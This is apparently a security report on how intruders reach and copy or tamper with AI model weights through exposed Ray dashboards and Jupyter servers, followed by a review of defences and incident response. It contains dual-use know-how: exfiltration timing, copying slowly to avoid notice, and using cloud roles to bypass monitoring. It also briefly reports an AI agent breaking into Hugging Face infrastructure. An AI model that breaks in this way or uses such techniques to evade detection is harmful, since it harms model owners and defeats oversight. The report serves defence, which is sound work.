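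An intruder can also use the machine's cloud role to list the storage buckets the role can open and download the checkpoints. The intruder can often use the role's credentials from another computer, or tell the storage service to copy the files to a bucket in a different account. The files then don't pass through the cluster, and somebody watching its network traffic would see only a few small requests.

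An attacker with the default role in Ray's AWS setup could reach every S3 bucket in the owner's account. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found machines with roles for EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Depending on their permissions, those roles could have given an attacker access to other clusters with their own models and secrets.

The third route is a token for a private model repository, such as the Hugging Face tokens that Oligo found in 2024. Someone who copies such a token can download the private models from anywhere until the owner revokes the token. The OpenAI tokens on the same clusters gave no access to weights.

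Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, was recently breached. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a key that the coding company Cursor had issued to Fireworks opened a storage bucket containing records of coding agents' work. Some of those records included credentials, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. No published account traces the breach to Ray or Jupyter.

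### How long copying takes

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry it in 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes. The table applies the same calculation to the archive and to a 2-terabyte model.

| What the intruder copies | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
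|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model, 140 GB | 3 hours 7 minutes | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Archive, 240 GB | 5 hours 20 minutes | 32 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Larger model, 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 4 hours 27 minutes | 27 minutes |

These are minimum times. A slow disk, a busy file server or a poor connection at the receiving end would lengthen them. Training checkpoints can be several times larger than the weights because they include information needed to resume training, but a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need to copy that information.

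Lumelsky and Elbaz saw one reverse shell that stayed open for 22 hours. At 1 gigabit per second, that is long enough to copy 9.9 terabytes. Copying the archive in that time would take only about 24 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. Intruders therefore had enough time to copy a model of ordinary size, but the shell and the archive come from different phases of the campaign, so the comparison doesn't suggest that anyone copied this archive through this shell.

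Size protects the largest models somewhat better. RAND (2024), a research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, reach terabytes, which makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. But an intruder could still have copied 2 terabytes in the 22 hours at 1 gigabit per second. Size helps mainly because somebody may notice a large transfer, and an intruder can make it less noticeable by copying slowly. A large transfer is also harder to notice on a cluster that regularly moves datasets and checkpoints to and from cloud storage.

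The source code in the archive would have been much quicker to take. A gigabyte of code takes eight seconds to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. The code may also be more useful to a competitor than the finished model, because the weights are enough to run the current model but the code and datasets may show a thief how to train the next one. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that the techniques behind an AI system are spread across code, documents and people's knowledge, and that a few lines of code can be enough to reveal some of them.

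### Why a miner might leave the weights alone

A miner earns money soon after it starts running, and the mining pool pays automatically. A stolen model earns nothing until the thief works out what it does and finds a buyer who believes it is genuine. A model trained to analyse one company's video feeds may be of little use to anyone else. Many models on GPU clusters are also free to download, so there is no reason to steal them.

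The published reports on the attackers' scripts fit this explanation. Qubitstrike's script searched the disk for file names associated with credentials. The ShadowRay 2.0 scripts checked for processors and GPUs, and at least one looked for AWS credentials. Neither report mentions a script that searched for weights files.

Miners' lack of interest in model weights shouldn't reassure an owner much. A thief can demand money from the owner not to publish a model. A miner who doesn't want the model can sell access to the cluster to someone who does. Lumelsky and Elbaz raise this possibility for the stolen database credentials. Several groups also often share one open cluster, so even if one ignores the weights, another may want them.

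There is already a criminal market for the use of AI models. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been stealing AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", using or reselling access that someone else pays for. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites Google and Mandiant research that found this can cost a victim up to $100,000 a day, with total losses of $1 million at some organisations.

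These criminals sell the use of a model, not copies of its weights. But someone with a copy of the weights could sell the same service without depending on a token that the owner can revoke. They would need GPUs to run the model, and the intruders in these campaigns already controlled many that belonged to other people.

### What missing records can show

An owner who finds a miner on a cluster often can't tell whether the intruder also took the models. Copying a file leaves the original in place. Linux doesn't normally record every file that a program reads, and AWS doesn't log individual downloads from S3 unless the owner turns that on. A rootkit like SANSAR's can hide the network connection during the copying. Deleting the cluster to remove the miner also destroys most of the remaining evidence.

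Monitoring can miss a theft if the intruder has valid credentials. An attacker used Fireworks' own credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. David writes that Uber's alerts never went off.

"No evidence of theft" can mean that someone checked good records and found nothing, or that there were no records to check. The ShadowRay cases are probably closer to the second, because Oligo mostly viewed dashboards from outside and had no complete logs of the companies' storage or networks.

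### Unfinished models at Fireworks

The Fireworks breach is also the closest recent case of criminals reaching a company's models. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal, describes two break-ins. In early October 2026, someone used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. On 24 October, intruders got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of the company's machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) adds that these were development machines and that the intruders ran an unauthorised workload on them.

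On 9 November Fireworks said that, for a limited set of accounts, the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The company didn't explain "incomplete", which could mean partial weights or an unfinished training run. A fragment of a weights file may be useless, while a checkpoint from late in a training run may work almost as well as the finished model. In Chinese-language coverage, 林 uses a word that suggests partial weights, while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, uses one that means unfinished.

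Under this report's grading, the weights were present and readable. It is less clear whether the intruders copied them. Greig writes that the criminals stole "AI-specific data", but Bloomberg reports only that the breach affected the models. Wiz and Oligo differ in much the same way.

According to 林, Fireworks' first notice, in October, said the company had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. The later break-in may explain some of the change in the company's account, but Bloomberg links the incomplete models to the earlier break-in. If Bloomberg is right, the company needed about a month, with professional investigators, to establish that intruders had reached the models. A research group renting a few machines would probably never find out that intruders had reached its models.

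The case also weakens the argument that criminals who want quick money will ignore weights. Fireworks' investigators blamed the early October breach on a financially motivated group, which reached the models even though its aim, 杨 reports, was to steal access tokens and resell them.

### Changing a model instead of stealing it

An intruder who can write to a weights file can change the model. This requires no buyer or large upload, and the owner may keep using the altered version. An intruder could also add misleading examples to the training data. This tampering would be harder to find later because the finished model would have learned from those examples.

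Oligo warned of both in 2024, and an attacker could have used the Hugging Face tokens it found to spread an altered model to anyone who downloaded it. The PyTorch file Oligo found in 2025 posed a further risk because it was in pickle format, which can run code when a file is opened. A tampered file could compromise the next machine to load it, although recent versions of PyTorch block most such code by default.

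Neither ShadowRay report describes an altered model or dataset. The ShadowRay 2.0 intruders killed training runs, but only to free the processors for mining. There is also no published case of anyone tampering with a model through an exposed Jupyter server.

Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that an intruder replaced a model the company was serving to customers with a publicly available copy of the same model that had been modified to rarely refuse requests. The replacement answered customers for 53 hours. The intruder used a route other than an exposed Jupyter server or Ray dashboard, or at least one that nobody has made public.

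Prime Intellect later tested the replacement and found that its scores on two tests of ability had not changed. On three sets of harmful requests, however, refusals fell from 98 to 1 out of 100, from 304 to 2 out of 313, and from 198 to 0 out of 240. A company that monitored only the quality of the answers could have missed the swap. The intruder didn't have to train anything or steal any weights, because both versions of the model were already public.

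Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder recorded customers' prompts or reached its other systems. The case shows that this kind of tampering happens, but the company didn't say in its notice how the intruder got in, so it's unclear whether an exposed dashboard was involved.

Tampering at a model-sharing site could affect far more people. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and accessed some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no evidence of tampering with public models.

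### Frontier laboratories and more capable attackers

There is no public evidence that anyone has reached a frontier laboratory's weights through Ray or Jupyter. That doesn't show the weights are safe, because Oligo names no victims and the laboratories publish little about how they configure their clusters. In its 2026 work on algorithmic insights, RAND writes that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures in its lower security levels, but this is a guess not based on an inspection.

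Weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak by 2024, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. In both cases, the files appear to have come from people with legitimate access.

A capable attacker would go to more trouble than a cryptocurrency miner because stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND's 2024 report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the report, the thief needs only knowledge of the model's structure, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

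*Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive co-wrote, says the report identifies 38 ways of attacking weights and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. The report's feasibility estimates come largely from interviews with experts, because there are so few public cases to study. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* lists running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials as the first two of the report's nine categories of attack. An open Ray dashboard lets an attacker run code without exploiting a software flaw, and the machine often holds credentials the attacker can steal.

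An attacker who wanted weights would probably not install a miner, as the ShadowRay attackers did, because mining slows the owner's work and raises the risk of discovery. They could instead take the cloud credentials, leave the cluster alone, and copy the checkpoints from storage later, perhaps after the training run had finished.

Public reports are much less likely to include an attack aimed only at stealing credentials. Oligo could identify intruders because they ran miners, opened shells and left their commands in the job history. Someone who only wanted credentials might leave one short job among hundreds, and the owner could easily mistake it for a colleague's.

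## Which defences break the chain, and what does each leave open?

Blocking public access to the port would have stopped the ShadowRay campaigns and the attacks on open notebook servers. Requiring a valid token would have stopped most of them even with the port open, but not the Marimo attacks, because Marimo's terminal skipped the login check. Neither defence helps once an intruder has a valid token or access to the private network. The other defences limit how far an intruder can get from one compromised machine and how long the intrusion stays hidden.

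### Keeping strangers away from the port

The simplest defence is to leave both tools on the loopback address and connect through an SSH tunnel, which also encrypts the traffic. Other people with accounts on the machine can still reach the port, and a web page open on the researcher's laptop can reach it through DNS rebinding. A tunnel is also less convenient for people who don't already use SSH, such as a supervisor who only wants to watch a training run.

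A private network or VPN lets a whole group connect without individual tunnels, but it also admits every other device on that network. Saglam therefore advises drawing the boundary "as tightly as the workload allows".

An authenticating proxy sits between the browser and Ray and forwards requests only from approved users. *How to secure Ray on Google Kubernetes Engine* (Bernsen and Thomas, 2024) recommended Google's version four days before Oligo Security reported the first ShadowRay campaign. Users sign in with an existing account, and the cluster's owner can remove one person without affecting the others. But a program inside the network can bypass the proxy by connecting directly to port 8265, so the owner also needs a network rule that accepts connections only from the proxy.

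The proxy can also clash with Ray's settings. According to Ray's guide to the planned version 2.61, a cluster with token authentication turned off rejects any request that has an Authorization header, which web programs usually use to send credentials. A proxy that adds its own Authorization header must remove it before forwarding the request.

The owner can check all of this from outside, for example with Anyscale's port checker. Its developers chose an outside test because a program listening on 0.0.0.0 is usually still unreachable from the internet, so checking local settings would raise many false alarms. But according to Ray's notes on the tool, it can miss an exposed cluster on Kubernetes, where the port Ray sees may differ from the one on the host machine. An ordinary port scan of the owner's public addresses avoids this problem.

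Commercial security scanners were less reliable when Karl and colleagues tested two in 2021. They set up 18 applications without a login as honeypots. One scanner detected the missing login on five of them, and the other on three. Only one scanner flagged Jupyter Notebook, and neither flagged JupyterLab. The slower scanner took several hours, and attackers broke into several of the honeypots in that time.

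In the same honeypots, the first attack on Jupyter Notebook came after 48 hours, and later ones came every 6.7 hours on average. An intruder would therefore probably find an open notebook before a weekly scan did.

### How Ray's token works

Ray's token works like a password without a username, and every node and every computer that submits jobs uses the same one. Each request carries the token in its Authorization header, and Ray checks it against the one the cluster started with. If the token is missing or wrong, Ray returns an error and does not run the job.

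This check would have blocked the test jobs that ShadowRay's intruders used to find open clusters. Saglam also lists Ray's agents among the protected components, so the token should cover the kind of job agent that SANSAR's operators used.

The token has three main weaknesses. One is that Ray sends it unencrypted, so anyone who can watch the traffic, perhaps from another compromised machine on the same network, can copy and use it. Ray's guide recommends encrypting the connection with an SSH tunnel, a VPN or a TLS proxy.

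When users share a single token, the cluster's owner also can't use it to tell who submitted a suspicious job, or cancel just one person's access. If one of five researchers leaves the group, their token still works because it never expires. To lock them out, the owner has to stop the cluster, restart it with a new token and give that token to the other four.

Anyone with the Ray token can run any code on the cluster. Ray's security page says that Ray has no access controls between developers who share a cluster. A submitted job can probably read the token too, because the job normally runs under the account that stores it. If a researcher runs a script containing a malicious package, the package's author could steal the token and submit jobs later.

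Clusters on Kubernetes can fix the second of these weaknesses. According to Ray's guide to this feature, Ray 2.55 and later can check through Kubernetes whether a particular person may use a particular cluster. An administrator can revoke one person's permission, although Ray may keep accepting that person's credentials for up to five minutes. Revoking it blocks new requests but would not by itself end a reverse shell that is already open. People with permission can still run whatever they like.

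### Individual logins for Jupyter

Jupyter's token also works for anyone who has it. For groups, the Jupyter project offers JupyterHub, which gives each user a separate login and notebook server. The security company Invicti recommends using JupyterHub instead of standalone notebook servers in production and connecting it to the organisation's existing accounts. An administrator can then close one account without affecting the others. If each server also runs under its own user account or in its own container, a compromised notebook doesn't automatically expose other users' files.

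An intruder with one user's password can still reach everything that user can. Invicti also suggests turning off Jupyter's terminal if nobody needs it. That would have only briefly interrupted Qubitstrike's operator, who typed commands there, because a notebook cell can run the same commands.

Add-ons can create another way in. Pluto Security found that jupyter-mcp-server, which connects AI assistants to notebooks and has over 400,000 downloads, accepted some requests without a login. An attacker could use these requests to redirect an assistant to a different notebook server, and could send them from a web page through DNS rebinding. Jupyter's own token doesn't prevent this because the requests go to the add-on.

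### Separating one cluster from the next

Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0 shows what isolation looks like when the platform sets it up. Kubernetes runs containers in small groups called pods, and by default any pod can usually connect to any other. Red Hat describes three protections that its platform applies to every Ray cluster:

- Network rules block connections from pods outside the Ray cluster, so a compromised web application elsewhere on the platform can't send Ray a job.
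- Mutual TLS encrypts the traffic inside the cluster and makes both ends of each connection prove their identity with a certificate. An intruder who reached the internal network could neither read the token from the traffic nor pose as a node without stealing a certificate.
- The dashboard uses the platform's own login, so a researcher who has already signed in to OpenShift AI doesn't have to do so again.

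Certificates have meant extra work for researchers. Red Hat's *Running distributed workloads*, a guide to an earlier version, tells users to add code to each notebook to create a certificate before connecting to Ray. Version 3.0 manages certificates automatically, but Red Hat also says that workflows based on its Python library "remain unchanged", so researchers may still need that code.

People who run Ray on other Kubernetes platforms can now get similar network rules from KubeRay. They can block all incoming traffic, all outgoing traffic or both, and then list exceptions, according to Anyscale's announcement of KubeRay 1.7. Ray's guide describes the feature as an early version that is off by default.

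None of these rules would have stopped ShadowRay 2.0 from spreading within a cluster. Its intruders used Ray's scheduler to run their script on every node, and KubeRay never blocks traffic between pods of the same Ray cluster. Mutual TLS doesn't help either, because the instructions come from a genuine head node with a valid certificate. Limiting this kind of spread means running several small clusters instead of one large one, which leaves some GPUs idle in one cluster while jobs wait in another.

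Bernsen and Thomas suggest a compromise in which teams share GPU machines but keep their Ray clusters in separate sections of one Kubernetes cluster. They warn that this is enough only if the code is trusted and the teams trust each other with their data. They also recommend running containers without root access, which would have been another obstacle to SANSAR's rootkit, and capping the number of GPUs each Ray cluster can use. A cap limits the rent an intruder can run up but doesn't restrict what the intruder can read.

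The shared platform can also have flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-10725* describes a flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account, such as a data scientist using a Jupyter notebook, become administrator of the whole cluster. eSecurity Planet's *Red Hat OpenShift AI Flaw Enables Full Cluster Takeover* lists versions 2.19 and 2.21 as affected. Red Hat rated the flaw "Important" instead of "Critical" because the attacker needed a login. That requirement offers less protection when a notebook server is exposed, because anyone who gets into the server can act as its owner.

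### Limiting what a machine can read and send

An intruder on a node inherits its cloud role, so the most useful change is often to reduce what that role allows. A notebook server's role might allow access only to a sample dataset, and not to the bucket that holds the model weights. The training cluster needs to write checkpoints and to read the latest one after a crash, but it rarely needs the finished models from earlier projects. If the operators move each finished model to storage that only a separate serving system can read, an intruder on the training cluster can take at most the model currently in training.

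Bernsen and Thomas advise giving each Ray cluster its own Kubernetes account, with no permissions until it needs them. They also suggest keeping that account's credential out of the containers, since Ray jobs don't normally need to control Kubernetes. Oligo found administrator access to Kubernetes on clusters in the first ShadowRay campaign, and leaving out the credential would have removed one common source of that access.

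Short-lived credentials are less useful to an intruder who copies them. *Workload identity (OIDC)* (Arderne, 2026) describes a system built by Trigger.dev, a company that runs background tasks for other businesses. A program requests a signed token when it needs one, and the token expires after five minutes. With this system, Qubitstrike's search for credential files would have found no permanent key to send to Telegram. But an intruder who is still on the machine can keep requesting new tokens, as the owner's programs do, so short lifetimes help most after the owner has removed the intruder.

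Limits on outgoing traffic would have disrupted most of the published attacks, which relied on downloads from code-hosting sites, reverse shells and connections to mining pools. The strictest version blocks all but a short list of destinations. A rule that filtered only by port and allowed 443, which secure websites use, would have let the ShadowRay 2.0 miner connect because it used that port too.

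Even a short list of allowed sites leaves gaps. One Marimo intruder downloaded a backdoor from Hugging Face, a site that many research clusters have to reach. If the rules allow a storage provider's whole service, an intruder may also be able to copy weights to a bucket in another account with that provider. The restriction also delays researchers, who have to ask for an exception whenever they need a package or model from a new site. A group can reduce the delay by keeping an internal copy of the packages it uses most.

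A speed limit on outgoing traffic is less disruptive, since most large transfers on a cluster are downloads or go to the group's own storage. At 10 megabits per second, an attacker would need 31 hours to copy out a 140 GB model. Passwords and source code are much smaller, so the limit wouldn't protect them.

### Measurements from outside the machine

An intruder with root access can change anything the machine reports about itself. SANSAR made busy GPUs look idle, and security software on the same machine may be as unreliable as the GPU readings. The owner can compare those readings with measurements the intruder can't easily alter.

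A power meter on the rack, for example, would show electricity use that SANSAR hid. SANSAR reported no more than 200 watts per GPU, but some of Nvidia's H100s use up to 700. Eight of them, a common number in one server, would have appeared to use at most 1.6 kilowatts while using up to 5.6.

| Measurement | Who can take it | Possible sign of an intruder | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use of the rack | Whoever runs the building, but not usually a customer who rents machines | High consumption when Ray has no job scheduled | A miner that runs only alongside real jobs |
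| Network flows (addresses, ports and amounts of data) | The network or cloud administrator | A long connection to an unknown address, or a large upload | The contents of encrypted traffic, and copies made within the storage service |
| Cloud bill | The account's owner | New machines, or unusual charges for data transfer | Mining on machines the owner already rents |

Karl and colleagues used this approach to keep their honeypots from harming anyone. They monitored processor and network use through the cloud provider's administrative interface and shut down any machine whose use rose above its normal level. They also configured the firewall through that interface, so an attacker with root access to a honeypot could not disable the monitoring or the firewall. Each honeypot sent its activity logs to a separate machine where existing entries could not be changed.

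The honeypot thresholds worked because an unused honeypot does very little. A GPU cluster may run at full load for weeks, so high usage alone doesn't prove a compromise. The owner has to compare usage with the list of jobs people meant to run.

Ray's default role on AWS also includes permissions over the machines' firewall rules, so an intruder using that role could change the firewall from inside the cluster. Controls outside the cluster are therefore dependable only if the role's permissions are narrow.

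### After a break-in

Deleting the miner isn't enough, because intruders often leave ways to restore it, and a second intruder may have got in through the same open port. Ray's notes on the port checker tell owners who confirm an exposure to shut the cluster down immediately, and warn that anything it had access to could be at risk. A sensible order for the rest is:

1. Block the machines' network connections from the cloud account, and save copies of their disks before deleting anything, since they may be the only evidence of what the intruder took.
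2. Working from a clean computer, revoke every secret the machines could read, including cloud keys, SSH keys, database passwords, model-repository tokens and Ray's own token.
3. Build new machines from a clean image, and put the new secrets only on those. An intruder who is still on an old machine could read the replacements too.
4. Search the logs of the cloud account and other services for anything the intruder did with the old credentials, such as creating a new user or renting machines.
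5. Compare the models and datasets with checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents) recorded before the attack, or restore them from an earlier backup.

The second step is the most tedious, but replacing only the secrets known to be stolen is risky because owners may not know at first how much an intruder reached. After a recent attack on the hosting company Railway, unrelated to Ray or Jupyter, Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, told all of Railway's users to replace every secret they had stored there, although early signs suggested that the intruder had reached only some of them. Three weeks later, Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, put the share of affected workspaces at no more than 1.85%, or about 100,000. Most users had replaced their secrets unnecessarily, but nobody could have known that on the first day.

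Railway also asked AI companies to revoke the keys its users had stored, which is faster than waiting for each user to act. The blog notice appeared on the evening of 21 October, almost 31 hours after Railway's engineers first noticed the intruder.

### Who should do the work?

Anyscale and its critics disagreed partly over whether a tool's makers should prevent these attacks by requiring a login, or its operators should do so by isolating the tool. Both approaches have drawbacks for researchers.

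Turning login on by default adds some work for researchers setting up a cluster, but almost none on a single machine. In the planned version 2.61, Ray's cluster launcher will also copy the token to every node, including workers that the autoscaler adds later. People who build clusters by hand will have to copy it themselves. Groups running Ray on top of Spark, another framework for distributed computing, must first put the token on every Spark machine. Some old scripts will stop working after the upgrade.

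Isolation takes more work, and the work is ongoing. Somebody has to run the network, approve exceptions and give new colleagues access, and researchers lose some freedom to download software or share a link. A company with a platform team can manage this, but a doctoral student renting a few machines usually can't.

The fairest division of responsibility is for software makers to provide a login by default and for operators to control the network. A maker can build a login once for everyone, including people who never read the security page. Only the operator knows which other machines share the network and which models are worth protecting.

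### Do secure defaults reduce exposure?

The best evidence comes from an internet scan that Karl and colleagues ran in June 2021, four and a half years after Jupyter turned on token authentication by default. They report that very old versions made up less than 5% of exposed Jupyter Notebook servers but 80% of the open ones. By their figures, more than half of the very old servers were open, compared with about 0.7% of the rest.

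That is a large difference, but the paper is inconsistent about its cause. Karl and colleagues found that most of the open servers ran releases from shortly after the change, which would mean that many users overrode the new default. Another passage describes hundreds of open servers as vulnerable by default, which would mean that most ran releases from before the change. In that case, the new default worked but many owners never upgraded.

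The scan also can't show how many servers would have been open without the change. People who run very old software may be careless in other ways, and no earlier count used the same method. Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebook unwittingly opens huge server security hole* reports that the company DataGravity found more than 350 open servers around the time of the change. If the two counts were comparable, the number of open servers would hardly have fallen, although the new default may have kept the number from growing as Jupyter became more popular.

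Results for other software in the scan suggest the same thing. Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, began creating a random administrator password in 2016, and 3.3% of its exposed servers were open, compared with 6.1% for GoCD, a similar tool with no default login. The much wider gap between Jupyter and cluster managers such as Hadoop is harder to interpret, because they have different users and purposes. MongoDB and Redis, two databases that also tightened their defaults, would be useful comparisons, but the scan didn't cover them.

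The effect of warnings is harder to judge. The documentation for Nomad, one of the cluster managers, included a prominent warning that the software was not secure by default, yet most exposed Nomad servers were open. All eight exposed servers running Polynote, a notebook tool with a warning on its download page, were open too. Karl and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive because the scan couldn't count servers that people had kept off the internet in response to the warnings.

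The evidence therefore favours requiring a login by default, but Ray's change will probably take years to have its full effect. Clusters may improve faster than notebook servers did, since people often build a cluster for one project and then delete it. But a new cluster built from an old container image still starts without a login.
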